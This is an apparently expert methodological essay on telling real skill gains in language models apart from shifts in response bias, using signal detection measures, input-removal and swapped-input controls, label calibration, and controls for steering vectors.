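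*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that steering a model towards fear improved its hazard ratings on 65 test cases, 37 of which were in the class "Red". Its score, a version of F1 averaged over the classes, rose by 0.174. But the criterion, c, fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and d′, the measure of skill, fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so skill seems to have got worse even though the score improved. However, the published values are exactly what the log-linear correction gives for 10 hits and no false alarms before steering, and 28 hits and 10 false alarms after it. The starting d′ therefore depends on a count of zero false alarms in 28 cases and could easily have been higher or lower. The evidence for a large shift in the criterion is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of skill.

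When a model says "yes" to almost everything, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both close to 100%, and the estimated d′ can be much too low. Hautus simulated an observer with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%. With 100 trials and the alternative correction, the average estimate was only 0.56. Qwen3-0.6B is the extreme case. The d′ computed from its answers was 0 and would have been about 1.75 after the threshold repair, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have mistaken a criterion shift for a large gain in sensitivity. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by computing the AUC before and after the repair if the model's probabilities are available. Otherwise, they can ask for a graded rating instead of a yes or no.

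The formulas also assume that both bell curves are equally wide. Suppose the "sound" curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the "flawed" curve, centred 1.5 higher, has one of 1.67. With the cut-off one unit above the centre of the "sound" curve, d′ is 1.3. Moving the cut-off down to that centre lowers d′ to 0.9, even though the curves are the same. Cacioli found unequal widths in every condition, with the narrower curve typically between half and four-fifths as wide as the other. One yes/no test cannot reveal the problem because it gives only one pair of rates. Ratings or probabilities provide many cut-offs, which make it possible to estimate the widths.

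Measuring bias on multiple-choice questions takes more than one number, because a model can favour any of the positions. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions and picks evenly at random among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. If steering makes it pick A on every question it can't solve, it still scores 55% on a test where each letter is right equally often, but 64% on a test where A is right 40% of the time. Shuffling the options, or asking each question in several orders, prevents this gain. Option order can also distort results when there are only two options. On short chat messages, the base version of OLMo 2 in Laubrock's study labelled 89% of the texts as AI with the options in one order and none of them with the options reversed.

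Open-ended tasks are the hardest to fit into the scheme because they often have no equivalent of a false alarm. If a model has to write a program that exploits a flaw, there is no second set of cases in which writing nothing would be correct. Response bias is also less of a worry there, since a habit of saying "yes" won't produce a working program, though a habit of refusing can still hide the skill. Researchers sometimes sort free responses into two classes so that they can compute d′ anyway, but the result then depends on how they sort them. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated a refusal as "yes, this request is unsafe" and everything else as "no". Clarifying questions, about a third of the responses under most of their prompts, therefore counted the same as full compliance. A prompt that replaced refusals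 with clarifying questions would make a model appear more permissive, even if the model helped with no more unsafe requests than before.

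## What does a test with the input removed show?

An input-removal control repeats a test after deleting, blanking or scrambling the part of the input that should decide the answer. Any remaining score above chance must come from something else, such as clues in the rest of the test or a default answer that happens to match the answer key. The control doesn't depend on counting false alarms, so it also suits tests where signal detection theory is awkward to apply, such as multiple-choice questions and questions about images.

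### From missing premises to missing questions

The method became common in research on natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On six of ten datasets, it significantly beat the rule of always giving the most common label. On SNLI, the largest dataset, it was right 69% of the time, against 34% for the rule.

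The clues came partly from how people wrote the sentences. SNLI's creators showed paid workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that, among other habits, workers often added a purpose when writing a hypothesis that the premise neither confirmed nor ruled out, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." A classifier can learn, without reading any premise, that sentences like this are usually labelled "neutral".

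Poliak and colleagues had to train a new classifier on the shortened inputs, so their result describes the clues in a dataset. With a large language model, an evaluator can delete part of the prompt and test the same model again, which shows what that model does without it. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models a few examples of the format, then only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. The models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. People had written HellaSwag's correct answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

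Stronger models can also pick correct answers from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks without the questions, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 chose the right option for 56% of the items in ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, where chance is about 25%.

### What each version of the control isolates

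Different deletions leave different things for the model to use.

| Change to the test | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|
| Delete the question and keep the options | The options contain clues, or the model worked out the question |
| Keep the question, empty the options and ask for a letter | The model remembers the letter from its training data |
| Show one option at a time and ask whether it is correct | Some options look right or wrong on their own |
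| Delete the image and keep the text | The text contains clues, or general knowledge is enough |
| Swap in the question or image from another item | The rest of the item contains clues |
| Replace the input with random tokens (word fragments) of the same length | Length or format gives answers away |
| Keep only the template, meaning the instructions and answer format | The model's default prior fits the answer key |

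Running several versions of the test on the same items can narrow down the explanation. Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorised the benchmarks by emptying the options, removing them, or making all four identical to the correct answer. Models could then do well only by remembering the correct letter, and they beat the baseline in only one case, and only barely. Memorising exact items therefore can't explain much of the choices-only accuracy. On ARC and MMLU, two of the benchmarks, models also did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, which suggests that they were comparing the options.

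The template-only version measures a default prior most directly, but it can't detect most shortcuts, such as the length clue in the pairs of flawed and repaired code, because it removes the text that contains them.

### Measuring the input's contribution in bits

Accuracy changes only when a model's answer changes, so it misses cases where the input makes a model more or less confident in the same answer. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use probabilities instead. They build on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which starts from a problem with the classical definition of information. Encrypting a text doesn't reduce the information it contains in the classical sense, but a reader without the key can't use any of it. V-usable information counts only what a particular family of models,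 V, can use to predict the answer:

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y)

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the input, Y is the correct answer and ∅ is a null input, such as an empty string. f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the correct answer given X. "Lowest" means the lowest value any model in the family achieves. The result is the number of bits by which the input reduces the family's uncertainty about the answer.

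To estimate it, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs and answers, and another on the answers with every input replaced by an empty string. They then compare the two copies on new items. For a single item with input x and answer y, the difference is called pointwise V-information, or PVI:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

The null copy, g, is trained without inputs, and the other copy, g′, is trained with them. In the earlier test, "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions, so the null copy learns to give "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the other copy reads a question and gives a correct "yes" a probability of 0.9, the PVI is log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.36 bits. If it gives a correct "no" a probability of 0.9, the PVI is higher, at log₂(0.9/0.3), or 1.58 bits, because the null copy gives "no" a probability of only 0.3. If reading the question lowers the probability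 of a correct "no" to 0.2, the PVI is −0.58 bits. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question gets zero bits, even though always choosing its more probable answer would score 70%.

The null copy has learned the best answer it can give without the input, so replacing a bad default with a better one doesn't raise the score. However, both copies have been fine-tuned, so the result shows what this kind of model can learn to extract from the input, which may be more than the original model uses under a given prompt. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) avoids fine-tuning by estimating PVI through prompting.

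The same approach can separate one clue from the rest of the input. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses conditional V-information, which measures how much the full input adds when the model already has an attribute of that input, such as its length. For the code pairs, conditional V-information could measure how much the code helps beyond its length. Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed inputs to find out which features mattered. Word order made little difference to the difficulty of SNLI, and 50 words contained most of the information that BERT could use in a popular hate-speech dataset.

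### Comparing the gap before and after an intervention

A single control shows how much of a score depends on the input. A study of elicitation needs to know whether the *gain* depends on it, which takes four measurements:

[A₁(x) − A₁(∅)] − [A₀(x) − A₀(∅)]

In the formula, A is accuracy, 0 and 1 mean before and after the intervention, x is the full input, and ∅ is the input with the decisive part removed. Suppose a model scores 40% with the full input and 30% without the decisive part. After steering, it scores 60% and 50%. The formula gives (60 − 50) − (40 − 30) = 0, so the whole 20-point gain also appears without the decisive part. If the scores after steering are instead 60% and 30%, the formula gives (60 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 20, so all of the gain depends on that part.

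Researchers who test models on images already use parts of this formula. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced "multi-modal gain" and "multi-modal leakage". Gain is the score with images minus the score without them. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024) defines leakage as the model's score without images minus the score of the language model it was built from, with negative values set to zero. If training on images is the intervention, leakage is A₁(∅) − A₀(∅), the part of the improvement from training that needs no image.

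Balepur and colleagues (2025) made all four measurements, which is rare. Their intervention was to let models reason before answering, and they tested it on 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy on full questions in 25 combinations, but raised choices-only accuracy in only 15. The contrast was clearest on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini and two other models did only slightly better with the questions than without them, so their scores could have come largely from the options. Reasoning widened this gap noticeably, which suggests it helped the models use the questions.

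Each of the four measurements also adds random error. With the scores in the second example, and if the four scores are independent, the standard error of the result is about 9.5 points with 100 questions and about 3 points with 1,000. A 20-point result from 100 questions is therefore only about two standard errors from zero. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the error, because some of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out.

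The formula measures how much the model's *answers* depend on the input, not its sensitivity. On a balanced yes/no test, a model that ignores the questions scores 50% on average whatever its default answer, so both ∅ terms are 50% and the formula reduces to the ordinary gain. It would therefore count the cut-off repair for Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered "YES" to every logic problem, as a 31-point gain, although the repair added no sensitivity.

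On an unbalanced test, a change in the model's default answer can distort the result. Suppose 80% of the functions in a test are flawed, and a prompt changes the model's answer when the code is removed from "not flawed" to "flawed". Its score without the code rises from 20% to 80%. In the earlier worked example, accuracy with the code rose from 64% to 79%. The formula gives (79 − 80) − (64 − 20) = −45, which suggests the prompt destroyed a skill, even though d′ stayed the same. Evaluators should balance the items before using the formula.

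### Scores on image tests without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, then repeated the tests with the images left out. They kept the same prompts, including the instruction to answer from an image. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

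These percentages are ratios of two accuracies, so they include answers that a model would get right by chance. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option questions from 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without. It kept 63% of its accuracy, but only 45% of its margin over the 25% expected from random guessing. Chance raises the ratio more on yes/no questions, where random guessing scores 50%. A model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 67% of its accuracy.

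Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added, but some of their own results contradict this. They published counts of correct answers without images for three models on three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro got 32% right without images, and the images added 37 percentage points. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, it got 38% right without images, and they added 40 points. Across the nine combinations, the models kept between 47% and 75% of their accuracy without images, which is still a lot for tests of visual understanding but less than the headline figure suggests.

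Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, and the models rarely mentioned that an image was missing. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions mirages. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Another of their experiments comes close to measuring a default prior. They asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a chest X-ray that was not provided, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. Answers naming a disease outnumbered "normal" results and failures to diagnose combined. On a test where most patients are ill, this default would earn points without any ability to read an image.

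Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions in its original training.

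This large gain counts as zero in the before-and-after formula, because the model can't process images and so necessarily scores the same with and without them. The training taught it regularities in the questions, such as which findings tend to be correct for which wording. This shows that a model *can* do very well on ReXVQA from the text alone, but not that the leading models did so, since they hadn't had the same training on the benchmark's questions.

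### How the wording of the control changes its result

A common way to find questions that don't need an image is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with their own approach, in which the prompt never mentions that the image is gone. They added a sentence telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should take its "best guess" and explain its choice. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

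Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model may use patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if an image were there, but ignore them when it is told to guess. That is possible, but they tested only one model this way, and the added sentence also asked for a written reason, which alone could have affected the answers. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator who asked GPT-5.1 to guess would have concluded that the benchmarks depended more on images than the control without that sentence suggests.

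Even naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. All four prompts in a before-and-after comparison should therefore differ only in the intervention and the missing input. If the evaluator uses the "guess" wording only for the control, A(∅) will be too low, and some of the score will appear to depend on the input when it doesn't.

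An intervention may also change whether a model answers when the input is missing. Suppose a model scores 40% with images and declines every question without them, scoring 0%. After steering, it scores 60% with images and guesses without them, scoring 30%. The formula gives (60 − 30) − (40 − 0) = −10, even though the model may have become better at using images. Evaluators can avoid this problem by requiring an answer or by giving refusals the score expected from chance. Balepur et al. (2024) did something similar, counting invalid answers as 0.25 on four-option questions.

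### What a model does with a missing image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation of why models answer questions about images they never received. In ordinary training, every question comes with the right image. The training therefore never penalises a model for what it does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model fills the gap by imputation, the statistical term for replacing missing data with likely values:

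p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here *a* is the answer, *q* is the question, *v* is a possible image, and p̂(v | q) is how likely that image is to accompany the question in the training data. The model averages its answers over possible images, weighted by p̂(v | q), which is roughly the same as answering about the single most likely image, v*. If someone asks about a fracture in a missing X-ray, the most likely image shows a fracture, because people tend to ask about what is visible. This would also explain the tendency to diagnose diseases.

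The proof shows only that training doesn't determine how the model behaves when an image is missing. The claim that models fill the gap by averaging is an assumption. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest two mechanisms: the model either represents a false image internally or answers from the text alone. They compared the log-probability that a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, gave to the correct answer after reading the question and after reading only "What is the answer?" On MMMU-Pro, reading the question raised this log-probability by 1.20 on average, so the text helped. On VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions, reading the question lowered it by 0.41. Text clues are therefore a poor explanation of the model's confident answers on VQA-RAD, and a false internal image may be a better one. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

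If the imputation explanation is right, a model asked a question without its image gives a default answer that depends on the question and can draw on real knowledge of which images usually go with which questions. Removing the image would then isolate what that particular image contributes, but not everything the model knows about images of that kind.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The training reduced the rate of mirage answers on such inputs from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. On a separate benchmark, accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original. If refusals counted as errors, such a model would score close to zero on a blank-image control, even though it may rely on text clues as much as before when an image is present.

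### Blank inputs and swapped inputs

A model that has almost always received real images might score low on a blank one because blank images are unfamiliar. Swapping inputs between items avoids this problem, because the model still receives an ordinary image or question. Ahmed and colleagues used three replacements for each image: an all-black image, a real one from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray, and a real one from a different domain, such as a scanned document. After training, blank images no longer produced mirages, and most of the remaining mirages came from same-domain images.

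A swapped image may support a definite wrong answer. If the question is whether the patient has pneumonia and the replacement shows healthy lungs, a model that reads X-rays well will answer "no", and its score can fall below what its default answer would have earned. The model can also be right by luck if the replacement shows the same thing as the original, although an audit of 3,000 same-domain pairs in the training data found only two likely cases. When blank and swapped inputs give similar scores, confusion from the blank and misleading evidence from the swap probably both had little effect.

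### When a model works out the missing question

A model can score well from the answer options alone without relying on a superficial shortcut. Suppose the options are a soda can, a styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink container. It could also infer that the question is about recycling and use knowledge about materials, which is closer to the skill the test was meant to measure.

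When the question is removed, models sometimes infer it from the options and sometimes rely on shallower cues. In the 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues, Llama 2 first guessed the question from the options and then answered its own guess. The researchers examined 43 ARC items on which it chose the right answer and its guessed question was answerable from the options. In 42% of them, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original. The 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of newer models. When a model tried to infer the question on ARC, its guess matched the original for 83% of the items it got right and 9% of those it got wrong. Some reasoning was much shallower, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

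*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tests for this distinction. Three models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guess matches the original question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly without recovering the question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this rule flagged 6% of the items, while counting every correct choice would have flagged 83%. Across 12 benchmarks, removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models.

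I am more cautious about the drop to 6%. The same audit found online 47% of the TruthfulQA items it checked, and a model that had memorised an item could recall the question from its options. The rule would then classify memory as harmless inference. The researchers' judge also agreed with human annotators on only 82% of the shortcut labels they checked.

In elicitation, a result of zero can therefore hide a real improvement. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model more chemistry. The model may get better both at answering chemistry questions and at working out missing questions from their options, so its score rises from 40% to 60% with the questions and from 30% to 50% without them. The formula gives zero, as it would for a model that had only learned that the longest option is usually right. Asking for free answers without options would help to separate these cases, because the model would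 have to produce the answer itself.

### When accuracies do not add up

The formula treats accuracy as the sum of what the model scores without the input and what it gains from reading it. This can't be right near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 90% without the input can gain at most 10 points from reading it, however skilled it is.

One alternative assumes that the model knows the answer from the input for a share *k* of the items and otherwise does as well as it would without the input. Its accuracy is then A(x) = k + (1 − k)A(∅), which gives

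k = [A(x) − A(∅)] / [1 − A(∅)].

For scores of 40% and 30%, k is 10/70, or 14%. For 60% and 50%, it is 10/50, or 20%, so the example that showed no gain under the original formula now shows a small one. For 60% and 30%, k is 30/70, or 43%. The new formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model is no more likely to know items that are easy to guess. When the two formulas disagree, the evidence for a gain is weak.

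Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without the input and 60 with it, the input may have fixed ten wrong answers and spoiled none, or fixed 40 and spoiled 30. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports gains and losses separately for this reason.

Removing the items that a model can answer without the input doesn't solve the problem either. Asadi and colleagues did this with a procedure called B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without its image. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But models may have answered many of those correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently and at random, at least one would correctly answer 58% of four-option questions, so the procedure would delete over half of a benchmark with no text clues.

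Every model also answered the remaining questions incorrectly without the image. After the cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on this set. Low scores therefore partly result from how the researchers chose the questions, and Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute measures.

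### Whether a model that could ignore the input does so

A high score without the input shows that the test contains usable clues, but not whether a model relies on them when it has the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on the language-inference task in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. The model RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI when trained on the hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that simple models had solved through clues and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label, keeping the hypotheses the same.

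One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise placed the girl in a green field, which made the hypothesis false, and the new one placed her in the Sahara, which made it true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. For seven of the eight kinds of label change tested, the full-input model was right on 75% to 90% of the edited examples. For the eighth, in which a neutral hypothesis became true, it was right on only 42%. So it mostly used the premise, even though it could have done fairly well on the dataset without one.

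A test can be unsound even if scores collapse without the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis revealed the label only together. A model given one of the sentences could do no better than chance, but a model given both could score 100% without understanding either. They found a milder version in SNLI, where adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The noun "camera", for example, helped it label "The young boy is crying" as false, probably because people in photographs tend to smile at cameras.

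Edited inputs can catch shortcuts that deletion misses. An evaluator can change the decisive fact and leave the suspected clue alone, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, or change the clue and leave the fact alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* takes the second approach with models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves a clue but leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the clue. In an elicitation study, the evaluator would run the edited items before and after the intervention. If steering has made a model better at finding security flaws, the model should flag a function more reliably when a flaw is added, and stop flagging it when the flaw is repaired without changing the function's length.

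## Does a prompt or a steering vector unlock a skill or push the model toward an answer?

Evaluators can remove the input to measure how much of a score depends on it. They can also change one part of a prompt, or swap one steering vector for another, to see which part of the intervention produced the gain.

### Worked examples with the wrong labels

A few-shot prompt puts some worked examples before the real question, such as three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and then an unmarked one. Such prompts usually raise accuracy. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the model learns the task from the examples by replacing the correct labels with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy generally fell by no more than about five points, so most of the gain remained.

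Although examples with random labels couldn't teach the model which reviews were positive, they still showed it which labels were allowed, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. When Min and colleagues changed those features instead, for example by using unrelated English words as labels, accuracy often fell much further than it did with random labels.

The model must therefore have had most of the skill already. But the examples also change how often a model gives each label, so it is still unclear how they helped. A model that calls nearly every review "positive" will improve once the examples make "negative" more likely. Four worked examples helped Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered "YES" to every logic problem, in roughly this way.

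Later work limited the result about random labels. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that how much wrong labels reduced performance varied widely with the task and the prompt. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept to their usual answers, while the largest followed the reversed labels and scored well below chance against the true ones. A large model can therefore learn a rule from its prompt, and part of its few-shot gain may come from information in the examples.

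### Subtracting a model's preference for a label

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured the label preference directly by keeping the examples in the prompt and replacing the real question with a meaningless input such as "N/A". In one prompt with a negative and a positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input, although the input favoured neither label.

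Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input, and then picks the label with the largest result:

p(label | question) / p(label | "N/A")

If the model gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive, the corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the answer becomes "negative". With two labels, this correction has the same effect as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. It doesn't change the order of the reviews from most to least positive.

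The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points without changing the model's ability to tell the reviews apart. Evaluators can therefore compare a new prompt against it. If the new prompt raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and correcting the old prompt's probabilities also gives 80%, a better cut-off is enough to explain the gain.

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that a task's typical vocabulary can itself push a model toward one label. "N/A" contains none of that vocabulary, so it doesn't fully measure the model's preference. They got better results by estimating the preference from random words drawn from the task's own texts.

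### An instruction that made GPT-5 hold back advice

These corrections need a fixed set of labels. Free conversation has none, so a shifted default is easier to miss there. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored models on "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice. A model played a user in 30 emotional-support scenarios, and a judge model rated the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on advice restraint than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, but only 0.32 points lower on average across all nine qualities.

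Huang and colleagues then added an instruction telling GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. Its score rose by 3.46 points, from about 5.9 to 9.32. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points from the same instruction, which was within the range of chance. They conclude that training had suppressed this ability in GPT-5, because an instruction could not have restored an ability the model had lost.

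To support that conclusion, the test would need users who wanted advice as well as users who wanted someone to listen. The main text describes no scenarios with users who wanted advice, so a model that never gave any could score very high. In signal detection terms, the text reports a hit rate (how often the model held back when it should have) but no false-alarm rate (how often it held back when it should have helped).

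The instruction also supplies much of the skill. Knowing when not to give advice means working out what a particular user wants, and the instruction tells the model what to assume. It resembles the French-English dictionary in the definition of a "reasonable" prompt. The result shows that GPT-5 can hold back when told to, but almost any chatbot can do that. It is still unclear whether GPT-5 can judge when to hold back.

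The size of the gain is uncertain too. With GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, two models from other companies, as judges, the gain was 1.67 and 1.50 points respectively, less than half the original figure. Both gains were still clearly above zero, so the instruction did change GPT-5's behaviour.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses a test that a model can't pass just by shifting its default answer. Each question describes an everyday decision with two possible actions, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group. The model answers each question twice, under instructions to follow opposite values. It passes only if it picks the matching action both times, after averaging over both orders of the options. A model that always favours personal choice follows only one of the two instructions, so it scores zero.

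Dierking and colleagues trained three models toward one side of such disagreements. The models' default answers moved to that side early in training, and their ability to follow the opposite instruction declined as training went on. Defaults and ability could also change separately. Further training Llama-3.1 to recognise which action matched which value raised its pass rate from near zero to over 90%, but the model largely kept its one-sided default.

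A version of this test for GPT-5 could keep each scenario fixed and change only whether the user asks for advice. The model would pass if it gave advice when asked and listened otherwise. The prompt would have to avoid hinting at whether the user would ask for advice.

### How a steering vector is built and added

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built a vector for each of 50 behaviours with the standard method. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They ran the 200 combinations through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations, *h*, at layer 15. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

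v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

When the model later answers a new question, the researchers add the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Anything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts ends up in *v*, whether or not the researchers intended it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors (2026)* found that a vector of this kind for PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, mixed a wide range of unrelated topics. If the prompts for "finds security flaws" also contain more "yes" answers, the vector will also push the model toward "yes".

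Where the vector enters the model matters as well. At the last layer, a model chooses between "yes" and "no" by comparing *h* with a direction *u* for each word. The difference between the two scores is h · (u_yes − u_no). Adding αv to *h* changes this difference by

αv · (u_yes − u_no),

which is the same number for every question. A fixed vector at the last layer can therefore only move the criterion on a yes/no test. (Models rescale their activations just before this step, but that doesn't affect which answer wins.)

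When a steering vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers process it together with the question, so the same vector can affect different questions differently. The results in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) are consistent with this. A single fixed vector added at lower or middle layers recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. A vector added near the output recovered much less, unless its strength could vary with the input.

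Bas and Novak also compared steering with prompting on the same model, scoring how strongly the replies showed the requested behaviour from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far lower on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but has trouble supplying facts. However, a high score need not reflect a skill, because the scores only measure how strongly a behaviour appears. For example, steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, or making things up.

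### Random vectors of the same length

The most common control replaces the steering vector with a random one of the same norm (length). If the random vector also raises the score, the gain may come from disturbing the model. *CogBias* (2026) compared vectors meant to reduce cognitive biases in models with 100 random vectors. Their effects were statistically indistinguishable in all eight combinations of vector and model. Where the gap was largest, the intended vector reduced the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087. With only 50 test items for each kind of bias, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it offers little evidence that the direction of the vectors mattered.

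*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) had the opposite result. A steering vector for using analogies raised Gemma-2-9B's main score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged.

A steering vector can beat random vectors without unlocking a skill. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.013 for random directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random vector therefore barely favours "yes" over "no". A vector that favoured "yes" without adding any skill would easily beat it on any test where "yes" was usually right.

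### Changing the strength

A dose sweep repeats the test at several steering strengths (α). Bas and Novak found that as α increased, the requested behaviour usually became stronger and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Across their trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A gain at one strength may therefore come with a loss of coherence or relevance that the headline score doesn't measure.

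The shape of the accuracy curve across steering strengths doesn't show whether steering changed the model's skill or its bias, because a shift in bias alone can produce a peak. For example, a model with a sensitivity, d′, of 1.1 and a criterion, c, of 1 says "yes" too rarely and scores 63% on a balanced yes/no test. If steering lowers c to 0 without changing d′, accuracy rises to 71%, then falls back to 63% as c reaches −1.

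Subtracting the vector has the same limitation. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, subtraction lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that normally produce analogies. This shows that the vector controls the behaviour in both directions, but a vector that only changed how often the model says "yes" would do the same. A sweep of steering strengths is more informative if the evaluator records hits and false alarms at each strength and checks whether d′ ever rises.

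### Questions that should not change

Another control is to apply the vector to questions where the behaviour would be wrong or out of place. Someone testing a vector for finding security flaws could ask the steered model whether Paris is in Japan. If it answers "yes", the vector is pushing it toward that answer. Concept injection, in which researchers steer a model with one concept and ask whether it notices anything, needs the same control.

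On creative-writing prompts that didn't invite analogies, the analogy vector made the model use more of them, and the average reply grew from 49 to 57 tokens. *From Geometry to Behavior* treats this as evidence that the vector represents the idea of analogy and doesn't merely simplify the text. That may be right, but the vector also made analogies more common whether or not they suited the prompt. This is weak evidence of an unlocked skill, because a model that had become better at using analogies would also leave them out where they didn't belong.

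### Which answers improve and which get worse

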